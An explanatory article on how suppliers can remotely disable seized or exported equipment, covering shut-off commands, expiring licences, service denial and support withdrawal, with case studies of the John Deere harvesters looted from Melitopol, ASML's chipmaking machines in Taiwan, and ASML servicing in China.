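# Remote disabling of seized or exported equipment in wartime and trade disputes

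## How equipment can be disabled from a distance

Remote disabling means that a supplier stops or limits equipment from a distance. The supplier can be the equipment's maker, the dealer who sold it or the company that runs a service it depends on. Since 2022, wars and trade disputes have repeatedly raised the question of whether a supplier can stop a machine that is now held by a government or by someone a government protects. The question arose over the farm machines that Russian troops took from the Ukrainian city of Melitopol, the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines in Taiwan, and the Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces used in Ukraine.

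Remote disabling is routine against ordinary customers. *Remote Lockouts*, an article from CGAP, a research group on finance for the poor, reports that 70 percent of Americans with subprime car loans had a device in the car that lets the lender block the starter. A driver who is behind on payments can do little about it. A state-backed holder is whoever has physical possession of the equipment with a government's protection, money or engineers behind them. Such a holder can take the machine apart without hurry and, on its own territory, control which signals reach it.

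A built-in means of disabling equipment remotely is popularly called a "kill switch". Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, apply the term to anything that rapidly shuts down a process thought to be causing harm, whether in a refinery or an AI system. For weapons, the idea gained some attention in 2014, when the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and three army divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment, including tanks. *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, an essay published in Scientific American that year, suggested a satellite-navigation limit that would make a missile useless outside one theatre of war, and an expiry date that a coded signal from orbit would keep extending. Both would count as kill switches, but someone holding the equipment would defeat them in quite different ways, so the term is of little use unless one knows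 the mechanism.

### Four means of disabling

A shut-off command is a message that stops a device. Samsung used one in July 2021, after looters took television sets from its distribution centre at Cato Ridge in South Africa. According to the company's press release, printed in Digital TV News' *TV Block Function implemented on Samsung TVs in South Africa* (2021), when a stolen set is connected to the internet, a Samsung server finds its serial number on a list of stolen sets and the system disables all its functions. Construction Equipment Guide's *Bobcat Machine IQ Remote Engine Disable/Enable Available Across Additional Equipment* (2024) describes a similar feature for work machines, which lets owners disable an engine from an app. A command works only if it can reach the device and the device has software to carry it out, so a looted television that never goes online keeps working.

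An expiring permission is a licence or code that must be renewed for a device to keep working. Companies that sell household solar kits on instalments in sub-Saharan Africa use both remote switching and expiring codes. USAID's *Pay-As-You-Go Guide for Off-Grid Energy Companies* (2021) describes kits with a mobile-phone link, which the company switches on after a payment and off when the credit runs out. These kits need a phone signal to be switched on or off. Other kits have a keypad. The customer pays, receives a code by text message and types it in, and the kit runs until the paid period ends. The kit itself never connects to a network, so a customer with no signal at home can take a phone to where there is one to receive the code. The seller cannot send commands to a keypad kit, but the power still stops if the customer does not enter a new code.

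The same idea appears in proposals for the processors that run AI. Petrie (2024) describes it in detail in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. Each licence is a small file containing the identity of one chip, an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks by which a processor steps through its work), a licence number and a regulator's cryptographic signature. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence is for this chip and that its number is higher than that of any licence already used. It then counts down the allowance and, at zero, refuses all computation until it has another valid licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for the chip to keep running at reduced capacity instead. A network is optional here too, because licences can be delivered on physical media, as *Toward a Global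 Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes. Enforcement then depends on the device itself, which needs a meter the holder cannot turn back, a record of used licences the holder cannot erase, and firmware (the built-in software that starts the chip) that the holder cannot replace.

Service denial means refusing a device access to a network or service that the supplier runs and the device needs. Mobile phones are an everyday example. Angaza's *How Pay-As-You-Go Product Activation Works* explains that a phone network checks its customers centrally, whereas each solar kit does its own checking. A phone barred from a network can still take photographs, but it cannot make calls on that network, and nothing inside the handset can change that. Service denial disables only the functions that depend on the service. Disconnecting the device from all networks does not help the holder, because the lost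 connection is the only penalty. To restore the lost functions, the holder needs another provider's service.

Support withdrawal means ending the supply of spare parts, engineers, software updates or data. It requires no link to the device, and the holder may not notice at first. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) warns that some computers need attention before May and June 2027 to stay connected to its update service. A computer that misses the date would still start the next morning. The harm comes later, sometimes through a third party. On the night of 11 October 2026, intruders switched the freezers in roughly 400 French supermarkets into defrost and held them there, as Heaton recounted in *Who can switch off the equipment your business runs on?* (2026). Danfoss, the Danish maker of most of the controllers, said that most of those affected were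 older models it had stopped updating years before, one of them phased out in 2016. These controllers had kept working without updates until the attack.

### Failing open and failing closed

A control fails open if the equipment keeps working when the control cannot be reached, and fails closed if the equipment stops. Web browser developers have argued for years about which is better, and their arguments apply almost unchanged to tractors and tanks.

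A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular name. If a thief copies the key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, and a browser can check with the issuer online whether a certificate is still valid. If no answer comes, the browser can either accept the certificate anyway, which the security blog post ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) calls soft-failing, or reject it, which the post calls hard-failing. All browsers soft-failed at the time, because hotel networks and overloaded servers would otherwise have disrupted ordinary browsing every day. But anyone in a position to misuse a stolen certificate can intercept the victim's traffic, and so can also block the check. An earlier post, ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), likened the check to "a seat-belt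 that snaps when you crash". A state can block the check for a whole population, since it controls the cables in and out of the country.

A shut-off command has the same weakness. The device keeps running until it receives the command, so the holder only has to block the signal by removing the antenna or the SIM card. Disconnecting equipment doesn't take an army's resources. During the French freezer attack, the supermarket chain Intermarché took another 100 stores off the internet as a precaution. The holder does have to maintain the block, though. ImperialViolet makes this point in favour of sending browsers a list of revoked certificates in advance, since an attacker would have to block the list constantly from the moment of revocation but could block a single check in a moment. Similarly, Samsung's block on a stolen television waits on the server until the set first goes online. How much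 this matters depends on how much the holder needs the connection, since a machine that does its job offline can stay offline permanently.

If a device needs a permission that expires, the supplier can disable it by not renewing the permission, and blocking the supplier's signals also stops the device. The 2014 ImperialViolet post recommended this approach for the web, arguing that if certificates lasted only days, nobody would have to deliver a revocation. The digital-rights group EFF has since made the same case for certificate lifetimes of ten days or less.

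### How long a permission outlasts seizure

An expiring permission does not stop a device at once. Suppose that it lasts L days, that the supplier renews it only as it runs out, and that seizure comes at a random point in the cycle. If x days have gone by, L − x remain. Every x between 0 and L is equally likely, so the average remainder is

(1/L) ∫₀ᴸ (L − x) dx = L/2,

and the most the holder can get is L. With L = 90, a seized device runs for 45 days on average and 90 at the outside. If the holder has seized many devices with staggered renewal dates, about half have stopped by day 45.

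The 90-day figure comes from Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates and has used that lifetime since 2015. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* says 90 days was short enough to encourage automatic renewal and long enough to allow manual renewal. L/2 somewhat understates the average time left on a seized device's permission, because careful users renew before the last day. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*, which announces a cut to 45 days by 2028, advises renewing about two thirds of the way through a certificate's lifetime. A user who renews a 90-day permission at day 60 always has at least 30 days left, and so does whoever seizes the device. If users renew at day R, the average time left is L − R/2. The last row below uses the optional six-day certificate, which Let's Encrypt's *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* says users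 should renew every two to three days.

| Permission lasts | Renewal comes | Shortest run after seizure | Average run | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | at expiry | 0 days | 45 days | 90 days |
| 90 days | at day 60 | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| 45 days | at day 30 | 15 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 6 days | every 3 days | 3 days | 4.5 days | 6 days |

These figures assume that the supplier learns of the seizure immediately and that the device holds one permission at a time, but neither is certain. In Petrie's scheme, a regulator might discover that chips are missing only at a random inspection. Each chip would also ideally store several licences to spare its owner interruptions, which would let a thief use it for longer.

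Making L very short would put loyal customers at risk, because a device cannot distinguish a supplier that refuses to renew from one whose renewal system has broken down. The shortest run in the table is therefore also how long the renewal service can fail before loyal customers' equipment starts to stop working. With six-day permissions renewed every third day, that is three days.

Accidents give some idea of the damage an expired security certificate can do. At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired inside software that Ericsson had supplied to the British mobile operator O2. The disruption lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, according to the regulator Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019). Engineers needed around 12 hours to identify a fix. In March 2025, Google's second-generation Chromecasts, which play video on a television, stopped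 working. Bitdefender's *Chromecast chaos* linked the failure to a ten-year certificate that had expired on 9 March. Google began sending out a repair on 13 March, but it reached only devices that were online, and owners who had reset theirs in the meantime waited up to a week longer (Google, 2025).

The Chromecast permission lasted a very long time, and it seems that nobody remembered to renew it. Short permissions make this less likely because they force users to automate renewal, but they also leave less time for repairs when the automation fails. That time matters more on a battlefield than in a living room. Scientific American ranked a switch that activates when it should not as a bigger concern than one that fails to activate, and noted that tanks start without a key because crews lose keys in combat.

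### Location and identity

A supplier who wants to disable only some devices needs a way to tell them apart. A geofence allows or blocks operation depending on where the device is, like the proposed limit on missiles. An allowlist is a list of individually approved devices, and all others are blocked. Petrie's licences are similar because each one is for a specific chip. Samsung did the reverse and listed the sets to block. This works only if the supplier knows the serial numbers of the missing sets.

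A device's location often does not show whose it is. Suppose a radio supplier wants to serve only one of two armies fighting over a valley. A geofence around the valley stops both armies' radios or neither's, and someone has to redraw it whenever the front moves. An allowlist of approved radios separates the two armies wherever they are, until the other army captures an approved radio. That radio keeps working until someone reports the loss and the supplier removes it from the list. Lists can also contain mistakes. Samsung had to offer customers a way to unblock televisions it had blocked in error, on proof of purchase.

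### Judging a case

Four questions go a long way towards settling what a supplier can do to a particular holder.

1. Where does the control sit, in the device or in something the supplier runs? A lock inside the device is on the holder's workbench. A gatekeeper in the supplier's own network is out of the holder's reach.
2. Can the supplier reach the device? A shut-off command is useless otherwise. An expiring permission is not, provided that the lock was there before the seizure.
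3. Can the supplier tell the intended target from other users? Feldgoise and colleagues observe that the broader a shutdown is, the more collateral damage it may do, and a supplier that would have to cut off its own customers may well hold back.
4. What can the holder do with time, engineers and substitutes? Engineers can look for a way round a lock, and another supplier may sell the missing part or service. Buyers can also act beforehand: Scientific American expected many arms purchasers to turn elsewhere if the supplying government kept the switch.

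Evidence on how equipment can be disabled remotely comes in three grades. The best is an observed case in which someone has established why the equipment stopped. Machines stop for many reasons, and an expired certificate can look like a deliberate act from the outside. Ofcom could establish the cause of the O2 failure because it had legal powers to demand information from the operator and also obtained information from Ericsson. Investigators rarely have such access to equipment in a war zone.

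A claim that equipment has been disabled is weaker evidence when it comes from an interested party. Samsung (2021) announced that it had activated its block on the looted televisions and said that this would reduce the incentive to sell them. It did not say how many sets had stopped working. The announcement may be accurate, but it would have deterred buyers of stolen televisions even if no set had stopped working.

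The third grade is a capability that has been reported but never used, as with ASML's machines in Taiwan. Such a report may be correct about the engineering without answering the fourth question, because no holder has yet had a reason to try to bypass the control.

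## The farm machines taken from Melitopol in 2022

Russian forces occupied Melitopol, a farming centre in south-eastern Ukraine, in early March 2022. Agrotek, a dealership there, sold machinery made by John Deere, an American company and the world's largest maker of farm equipment. Fylyppov and Lister reported the looting of the dealership for CNN on 1 May in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, and most later writers have relied on their report.

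Russian troops first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder. Over the next few weeks they took everything else, 27 machines in all, worth nearly $5 million. The combines cost $300,000 each. A camera recorded a white "Z", the mark of the Russian invasion force, on one of the lorries. Some of the machines went to a nearby village, but others travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, a Russian republic in the Caucasus, where their GPS last placed them in the village of Zakhan Yurt. The looters then found that they could not start the harvesters, which CNN's source said had been "locked remotely". By 1 May the equipment was apparently standing idle on a farm near Grozny, the Chechen capital.

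### How good the evidence is

The theft itself is well attested. On 5 April, almost four weeks before CNN's report, Melitopol's mayor, Ivan Fedorov, wrote on Facebook that the occupiers had looted more than €1.5 million worth of goods from two machinery dealers, Technotorg and Agro-Tech Invest, and that GPS showed the equipment in Crimea and Chechnya. Ukrainska Pravda carried his post in *Property of Melitopol shops looted by invaders found in Crimea and Chechnya* (2022). Fedorov was a party to the war, but he gave his name, and his account agrees with CNN's on where the machines went. His lower figure need not conflict with CNN's, since the looting went on for weeks. At the end of April, the Ombudsman of Ukraine's *Russia is massively robbing farmers in the temporarily occupied territories of Ukraine* (2022) described a convoy with disguised number plates taking grain and the last of the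 farm machinery to Crimea. Neither the mayor nor the ombudsman mentioned remote locking.

CNN had one source for its report of the lock, a Ukrainian businessman in the Melitopol area whom the reporters left unnamed for his safety. Fylyppov and Lister describe him as familiar with the details of the case but do not explain how he knew what had happened on a farm 700 miles away. He may have learned it from the machines' data link, which can show whether an engine has run.

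Most retellings leave out a second piece of evidence. The German broadcaster DW found that the dealer had posted several times on Facebook about the thefts, listing Deere harvesters and machinery made by the Swedish firm Väderstad. Väderstad commented on the posts that the machines had been remotely locked, so a named company did make the claim publicly. But Väderstad is known for seed drills and cultivators, which are towed by tractors and have no engine to lock. The company may have meant the electronics that control seed flow on its drills, or it may have been repeating what the dealer had told it about the harvesters.

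No statement by John Deere about the machines taken from Melitopol has surfaced in English, Ukrainian or Russian. The Drive (2022) asked the company for details and had received no reply by the time it published. Reichenberger (2022), in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, put questions to several major manufacturers, with the same result. In *John Deere Suspends Shipments to Russia*, the company described how it was cutting back its Russian business but did not mention the Melitopol machines.

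It is also unclear who locked the machines. CNN's source did not say, and later reports differ. The trade magazine Farm Equipment (2022) said it was the dealership. Entrepreneur's *John Deere Remotely Disables Tractors Stolen in Ukraine by Russian Troops* credited Deere, and Telishevska, in *Russia has taken stolen harvesters from Melitopol to Chechnya*, credited "the owners". The writer and activist Cory Doctorow gave two answers on his blog Pluralistic. His subtitle referred to what John Deere had done to the looters, but his text said the dealership had done it. All of these writers relied on the CNN report, so their accounts are not independent evidence.

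The number of locked machines is also uncertain. Fylyppov and Lister wrote that the thieves could not use any of the equipment, but the man they quoted spoke only of harvesters. At $300,000 each, a haul worth less than $5 million can have included at most 16 combines, so at least 11 of the 27 machines were something else. Some were tractors, which a supplier could lock in the same way, and others were seeders. Reichenberger wrote only that "some of the equipment" had been disabled. Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* (2022) included a video of Deere tractors and combines by the German maker Claas on lorries under police escort, but the Ukrainian caption places that theft in the Donetsk region, not in Melitopol, so the video does not help establish the number.

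The claim that the farm machines taken from Melitopol were remotely disabled comes from interested parties, and no independent person is known to have inspected the machines. The claim is believable because the technology existed, a named witness described the tracking, and two parties mentioned a lock.

A later claim from Chechnya is supported by much less evidence. In September 2024 Ramzan Kadyrov, the republic's leader, accused Elon Musk of remotely disabling a Tesla Cybertruck. Kadyrov said the truck had been used in combat in Ukraine with a machine gun mounted on it and had performed well until then. A month earlier he had described it as a gift from Musk, which Musk denied, according to Bloomberg's *Chechen Leader Kadyrov Says Musk Remotely Disabled Cybertruck* (2024). Tesla had not commented when Bloomberg published. Musk's denial was about the gift and came before the accusation,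 so it is not evidence about the shutdown. The truck may have broken down, and Kadyrov, who had boasted of owning it, had an obvious reason to blame Tesla.

### What kind of lock it was

A modern tractor or combine contains several small computers, called controllers, joined by an internal network. The engine controller controls how much fuel is injected and when, so the engine will not run if it injects none. A telematics terminal on the same network has a SIM card and exchanges data with the maker's servers over the mobile phone network. It reports where the machine is and how it is working. Dealers' mechanics use a diagnostic program (Deere's is called Service Advisor) to read fault codes from the controllers and load new software onto them. They can connect it by cable or, with the remote version, through the terminal.

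John Deere's (2018) telematics contract for customers in the European Union, Ukraine, Russia and several other countries describes this remote access. The access lets dealers diagnose and service a machine and update the software of its components from a distance. John Deere also tells owners that they can download updates directly to the embedded controllers of machines with a suitable terminal. An office computer could therefore reach the controllers inside a combine, and anyone able to change the engine controller's software or settings could in principle prevent the engine from starting. The contract does not list an engine lock among its services, though, so how the sender used this access can only be inferred.

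The contract requires customers to tell Deere immediately if equipment is stolen, and it allows Deere to cut off the telematics service to a stolen device. That would be service denial, which would not have stopped a harvester because the engine would still work. It would also prevent the owner from tracking the machine. Whoever tracked the Melitopol machines to Zakhan Yurt needed the telematics service to stay on.

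A shut-off command fits the reports better than the other three means of remote disabling. DW wrote that someone had remotely activated anti-theft devices, and Doctorow (2022), in *20 May 2022*, wrote of a "self-destruct code". Nobody has described a permission that expired. A geofence is conceivable, because DW mentions one in connection with the tracking, and some machine tools lock themselves when moved. But the geofence in Deere's contract only sends the customer a text message when the machine leaves its zone.

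*Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022), an article for the security publication CSO, instead attributes the shutdown to "VIN-locking", but gives no source. A VIN (vehicle identification number) lock ties an electronic part to one vehicle, so a replacement does not work until an authorised technician enters a code. This obstructs repairs but does not by itself stop a working tractor. It could have made the looters' job harder if they tried to replace a locked controller with one from another machine.

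The best sign that such a command could reach the machines is that they were still reporting their position from Chechnya. Deere's contract provides for roaming on local operators' networks, and Russia was among the countries it covered. The looters could have escaped the tracking by disconnecting the terminals in Melitopol, and the lock as well if nobody had sent the command yet, but they apparently did not think of it. Later looters could more easily have known to do this, since newspapers around the world had by then explained how the harvesters were tracked.

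### What the looters could do about it

CNN's source believed the looters had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the protection. He added that the looters would earn some money even if they sold the harvesters for spare parts. No later trace of the machines has surfaced in any of the three languages, so it is unknown whether the consultants succeeded or how long the lock lasted.

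The available dates give at best a minimum for how long the lock held. GPS showed looted machinery in Chechnya by 5 April, and the harvesters were reportedly still idle on 1 May. The looting began with two combines, so the harvesters were probably among the first machines to leave. If so, the lock had held for most of a month. The delay probably did the looters little harm, because farmers in southern Russia do not start cutting wheat until about June. A combine would have stood idle in April anyway, and the consultants had time to work on the lock before anyone needed the machine.

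The parts market was also becoming more favourable to the looters. Deere suspended shipments to Russia after the invasion and let its contracts with Russian dealers lapse in November 2022, so Russian farmers who already owned Deere machines had to look elsewhere for parts. A combine that will not start can still be stripped for its gearbox, axles and tyres, none of which needs a dealer's code. An engine lock therefore reduces the amount a thief can get for a combine but does not eliminate it.

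It is unclear how much backing the looters had from the Russian state. They had soldiers, army lorries and an occupied city in which nobody could stop them. But CNN's source described rival groups of troops, some coming in the morning and others in the evening, and the machines ended up on a farm with hired consultants. That sounds more like soldiers enriching themselves than a government programme. Nobody has reported that engineers working for the Russian state ever tried to open the lock. Even if it held for good, that would show only that such a lock can frustrate people who want to use or sell a tractor. A ministry that needed the machines could have put far more effort into unlocking them.

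### How well such locks stand up to physical access

Three months after the CNN report, a security researcher who calls himself Sick Codes presented a "jailbreak" of two Deere displays at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas. A jailbreak gives the user full control of a device's operating system. The displays, the 2630 and the 4240, are screens that farmers use in the cab. According to a summary for dealers in Farm Equipment (2022), he altered their circuit boards to bypass the check meant to admit only authorised dealers. He demonstrated his control by playing the shooting game *Doom* on one of them. The work took months of trial and error, but Sick Codes thought that someone could use what he had learned to build a tool that would make the job much easier.

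Deere replied that he had needed "invasive/persistent physical access", had taken the product apart and had reverse-engineered its software. The company said that no customer's or dealer's equipment, networks or data had been at risk. This is a fair answer for a farmer worried about hacking over the internet, but it doesn't address looters, who have unrestricted physical access to the machines they take.

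The demonstration did not show whether a locked harvester could be unlocked this way. Sick Codes broke into displays and did not claim to have removed an anti-theft lock. The engine controller is a separate computer with its own protections. After he published an earlier set of flaws in 2021, tractor companies including Deere began fixing some of them, but such fixes reach only machines that receive updates. A stolen combine kept offline still has whatever flaws it had on the day of the theft.

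Unofficial tools also circulated, many of them from Ukraine. American farmers tired of waiting for dealers had been buying cracked Ukrainian copies of Deere's software, including its diagnostic programs. Doctorow predicted that if the looters ever got the machines running, they would probably use Ukrainian software. Whether this could work depends on how the machines were locked. A copied diagnostic program might clear a setting stored in the machine, but it could not produce an approval that only Deere's servers can issue.

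Trains in Poland are a fuller test, because engineers there found the locks and removed them. In 2022 several trains built by the Polish manufacturer Newag refused to start after an independent workshop had serviced them for a regional railway. The workshop hired members of the Polish security research group Dragon Sector, who extracted the software from the trains' computers and studied it without Newag's help. In a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg in December 2023, they described hidden conditions that would immobilise a train. One was standing still for too long, as a train does during a long overhaul. Another was being inside a geofence drawn around the workshops of Newag's competitors. Newag denied putting any such locks in its software and took the researchers and the workshop to court.

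The conditions that triggered the lock were already inside the trains, so cutting the radio link would not have prevented it, though it might have in Melitopol. The researchers, who were working for a repair business, still got the trains running again within months. They had whole trains to experiment on and a customer who would pay to have them back in service. A government that has seized equipment can offer engineers at least the same access and funding.

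### The risk to lawful owners

Doctorow objected to the popular version of the Melitopol story, in which the looters got what they deserved. He argued that if Deere or its technicians can stop any tractor anywhere, so can anyone who hacks, pressures or deceives them. Russia was an obvious candidate, since its hackers had already attacked Ukrainian infrastructure and might use the method that stopped a few stolen harvesters against Ukrainian agriculture as a whole. A partial precedent in car lending dates from 2010, when an intruder broke into a Texas car dealership's remote-disabling system and shut down more than 100 customers' cars.

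Doctorow also maintained that Deere had built its locks to control American farmers, who must pay a technician to enter an unlock code after some repairs, and not to stop foreign looters. His evidence concerns repair locks and does not show why Deere's machines could be shut down remotely. Remote shutdown could also be a defence against theft, which affects farm machinery all over the world. DW noted that insurers recommend GPS tracking and that many manufacturers offer software to disable a stolen vehicle. John Fulton, a professor of agricultural engineering at Ohio State University, told CSO that the ability to find and stop stolen equipment was "a positive benefit of the technology". Doctorow conceded that locks make stolen goods a little less valuable and make it harder for outsiders to plant malicious code, but he thought the danger of somebody disabling every machine at once was far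 graver.

Fulton doubted that danger. He said hackers could do serious damage only by breaking into one of the big manufacturers, and even then they would have to attack farm by farm. In May 2022 the tractor maker AGCO had to halt production after an attack with ransomware, software that makes a victim's data unusable until the victim pays. But halting production does not disable tractors already sold, and nobody is known to have disabled tractors in large numbers.

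The disagreement depends on whether one person can send the command to many machines at once. Manufacturers design remote updates to reach many machines, so Fulton's farm-by-farm account is right only if each lock needs its own approval, and Deere has not publicly explained whether it does. An attacker might not need to go through Deere's headquarters. Under the 2018 contract, all Deere dealers can see a machine's diagnostic data and use the remote service program until the customer restricts their access. Agrotek had eight stores, and the troops who emptied the one in Melitopol presumably had its office computers too. If a dealer's login was enough to lock a harvester, the troops may have been able to lock other people's harvesters, at least until someone outside the city cancelled that store's access.

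## ASML's chipmaking machines in Taiwan

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon wafers with light, a process called lithography. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which a machine generates by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Mirrors direct the light through a vacuum to a mask bearing the circuit pattern, then onto the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Each machine is about the size of a city bus and sold for more than €200 million in 2024. The newest model can cost up to $400 million, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). The largest buyer is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs. About 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory and has not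 ruled out taking by force.

A Chinese invasion force could capture machines far more valuable than the harvesters seized in Melitopol, and it would have government engineers to work on them. The public evidence that anyone could disable the machines remotely comes from a single news report.

### The Bloomberg report

On 21 May 2024, Diederik Baazil, Cagan Koc and Jordan Robertson reported for Bloomberg that ASML and TSMC "have ways to disable" the machines if China invades Taiwan. Their sources were all unnamed people familiar with the matter. Two of them said that American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts. Two others said that ASML had reassured Dutch officials at a meeting that it could disable the machines remotely. The same two sources said that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion to assess the risks.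 ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and three American government bodies did not reply.

Bloomberg reported that EUV machines need regular servicing and updates and that, "as part of that", ASML can force a shut-off that would act as a kill switch. It did not explain what ASML would send, whether the machine would have to be online to receive it, or whether TSMC could block or reverse it. It also did not explain how TSMC itself would disable the machines. Nobody has published a technical description since, and there is no known case of ASML using the shut-off against a customer.

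Several retellings went further than Bloomberg's original report. The Bangkok Post's edited version opened by saying that plans were in place to disable the machines, when Bloomberg had reported only an ability to do so. Data Center Dynamics wrote that ASML had reportedly installed a kill switch, and that it had run the simulations. According to Heise's *In case China invades Taiwan*, ASML gave its assurance to the American government. NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024) added that TSMC had given the same assurances. The Next Web's *Chip wars* (2024) suggested that the shutdown would come through a software update and that one of ASML's millions of lines of code might well contain a kill switch. All five relied on Bloomberg for their accounts of the shut-off, so they are probably mistaken or guessing where they differ from it.

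Two people told Bloomberg that ASML gave an assurance. They may have been present when it did, but Bloomberg does not indicate that either had seen the shut-off work or knew how it was built. ASML had a reason to reassure the Dutch government, which decides which machines it may export and was under American pressure to allow fewer. It also had a reason not to mislead the government, since officials could have exposed a false claim by asking a technical question. ASML writes the software that controls its machines and its engineers work on them regularly, so it is quite believable that the company has some way to stop them remotely. The report contains no evidence on whether the machines would stay stopped for long in Chinese hands.

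### How the shut-off might work

The phrase "remotely force a shut-off" most naturally suggests a command, which would have to travel from ASML across TSMC's own network to a machine inside a TSMC plant. Some customers do part of the routine maintenance themselves under joint service contracts, which Bloomberg said give clients like TSMC access to their machines' systems. Whoever controls the plant can therefore probably block the command by disconnecting the machine from the network. The Melitopol looters left their harvesters online, apparently out of ignorance, but the ASML shut-off has been public knowledge since 2024, so Chinese planners have had time to learn about it.

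Chinese troops could not unplug the machines until they had crossed roughly 100 miles of water and fought their way to the plants, which would probably give ASML or TSMC time to act if the undersea cables still worked. Deciding when to act is harder. If ASML sends the command early, it halts most of the world's supply of advanced chips over an invasion that may fail or never come. If it waits until Chinese troops reach the plants, the network may already be down. TSMC's own staff could disable the machines by hand without a link to the Netherlands, but they would face the same decision.

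The Next Web's version, in which a software update disables the machines, could mean two things. If ASML planned to send the update after the invasion, the new holder would refuse to install it. If an earlier update had already put a lock in the machine, the lock could wait for a command, which has the weakness just described, or it could stop the machine unless ASML kept renewing a permission. An expiring permission would work even if the machine were disconnected, but it would put TSMC's most valuable equipment on a timer that ASML controlled, and nobody has reported such a timer.

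If China seized the machines, its engineers could also try to break any lock built into them. The Polish researchers who unlocked the Newag trains needed months, and EUV machines are far more complicated. A mistake could ruin a machine, and China cannot buy a replacement. But China might capture dozens of similar machines to practise on, along with TSMC's technical records and perhaps some of its staff.

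The officials may also have been reassured simply because ASML could stop sending parts, software and engineers. This support withdrawal would certainly happen in a war, whether or not a command or a lock existed, and an invader could not block it. However, the words "remotely force" describe it poorly, and Bloomberg's sources described the need for spare parts as a separate matter.

*ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024), an article in the technology publication The Register, quoted an analyst who questioned the point of disabling the machines, since they would be difficult to run for long without ASML's on-site support. ASML declined to discuss a kill switch with The Register but confirmed that its equipment needs a great deal of maintenance.

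### What the machines need in order to run

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had made a broader version of this argument in an interview with CNN before the Bloomberg report appeared. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," he said, because an invasion would leave its factory "non-operable". The plant, he explained, depends on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and engineering software. Liu's company stood to gain from convincing Beijing that an invasion would be pointless. But his argument doesn't depend on a secret switch, and much of it can be checked against how the machines work.

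Lithography machines position each layer of a circuit to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) of the layer below. Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, explains that even a slight drift lowers the share of usable chips, so technicians must recalibrate the machines regularly. The light source, the optics and the stage that moves the wafer contain parts that must be replaced at fixed intervals. In an EUV machine, tin from the light source gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, so technicians have to clean or replace it. The software also changes as the chipmaker adjusts its process. The chipmaker's own staff do some of this work, but the Chinese plants that Huxiu describes still rely heavily on ASML to calibrate the core modules and trace difficult faults. As a rough indication of how much support its machines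 need worldwide, ASML earned about €3.3 billion, or 28 percent of its sales, from machines already in customers' plants in the third quarter of 2026.

Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines "quickly stop working" without ASML's spare parts, but did not say how quickly. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis of a bill before the US Congress, reports that some experts expect the Dutch and Japanese tools in China's most advanced plants to stop working within a year of losing service. Its author doubts that the plants would shut down. Neither estimate rests on a published test, and the Chinese plants have older ASML machines, not EUV.

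A single estimate of how long captured machines would run would be misleading, because the holder can choose how fast to use up the parts. Suppose an invader captures 100 machines, each dependent on a part that lasts six months, with no spares. The parts then allow 100 × 6 = 600 machine-months of work. If all the machines run at once, they all stop after six months. If only ten run at a time and engineers take parts from the other 90, production lasts 60 months, or five years, at a tenth of the rate. Some parts would age in storage or fit only one machine, so the actual time would be shorter. A government that wants processors for its weapons may still accept such a small and wasteful supply, although a company selling phone chips needs volume and a high share of good chips.

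Lithography is also only one step in chipmaking. A plant needs etching and deposition tools, very pure chemicals and steady electricity, and production stops if it loses any one of these. Liu's argument applies to all of them, and remotely disabling the EUV machines has no further effect on production once another shortage has closed the plant.

### The dispute over servicing ASML machines in China

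China offers a partial test of what happens when outside support ends, because its chipmakers own many older ASML machines. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine there, but it has sold deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of a longer wavelength. The best of these are immersion machines, in which a film of water between the lens and the wafer sharpens the image. Huxiu cites an estimate that Chinese plants had imported about 343 immersion machines by early 2026, around 270 of them the NXT:1980i model. The estimate counts imports, so some of the machines may no longer be working.

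The Netherlands began requiring export licences for some advanced DUV machines in September 2023 and added the NXT:1970i and 1980i a year later. These rules did not ban exports completely, and they did not generally stop ASML from servicing machines it had already sold. Fortune (2024) reported that the United States was pressing the Dutch to stop this servicing and noted that the machines need constant maintenance. According to NL Times, China's ambassador to the Netherlands had already warned that limits on servicing would probably damage relations.

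In April 2026, members of both American parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a summary from the office of Rep. Baumgartner, one of the bill's sponsors, named five Chinese chipmakers whose plants would no longer receive exports, servicing or technical support. Servicing includes almost everything a supplier does after a sale. Huxiu lists calibration, repair, fault diagnosis, software updates, training and help with adjusting the process, on site or remotely. If allies did not adopt matching rules, the United States would apply its own to their companies, on the grounds that the machines contain American technology.

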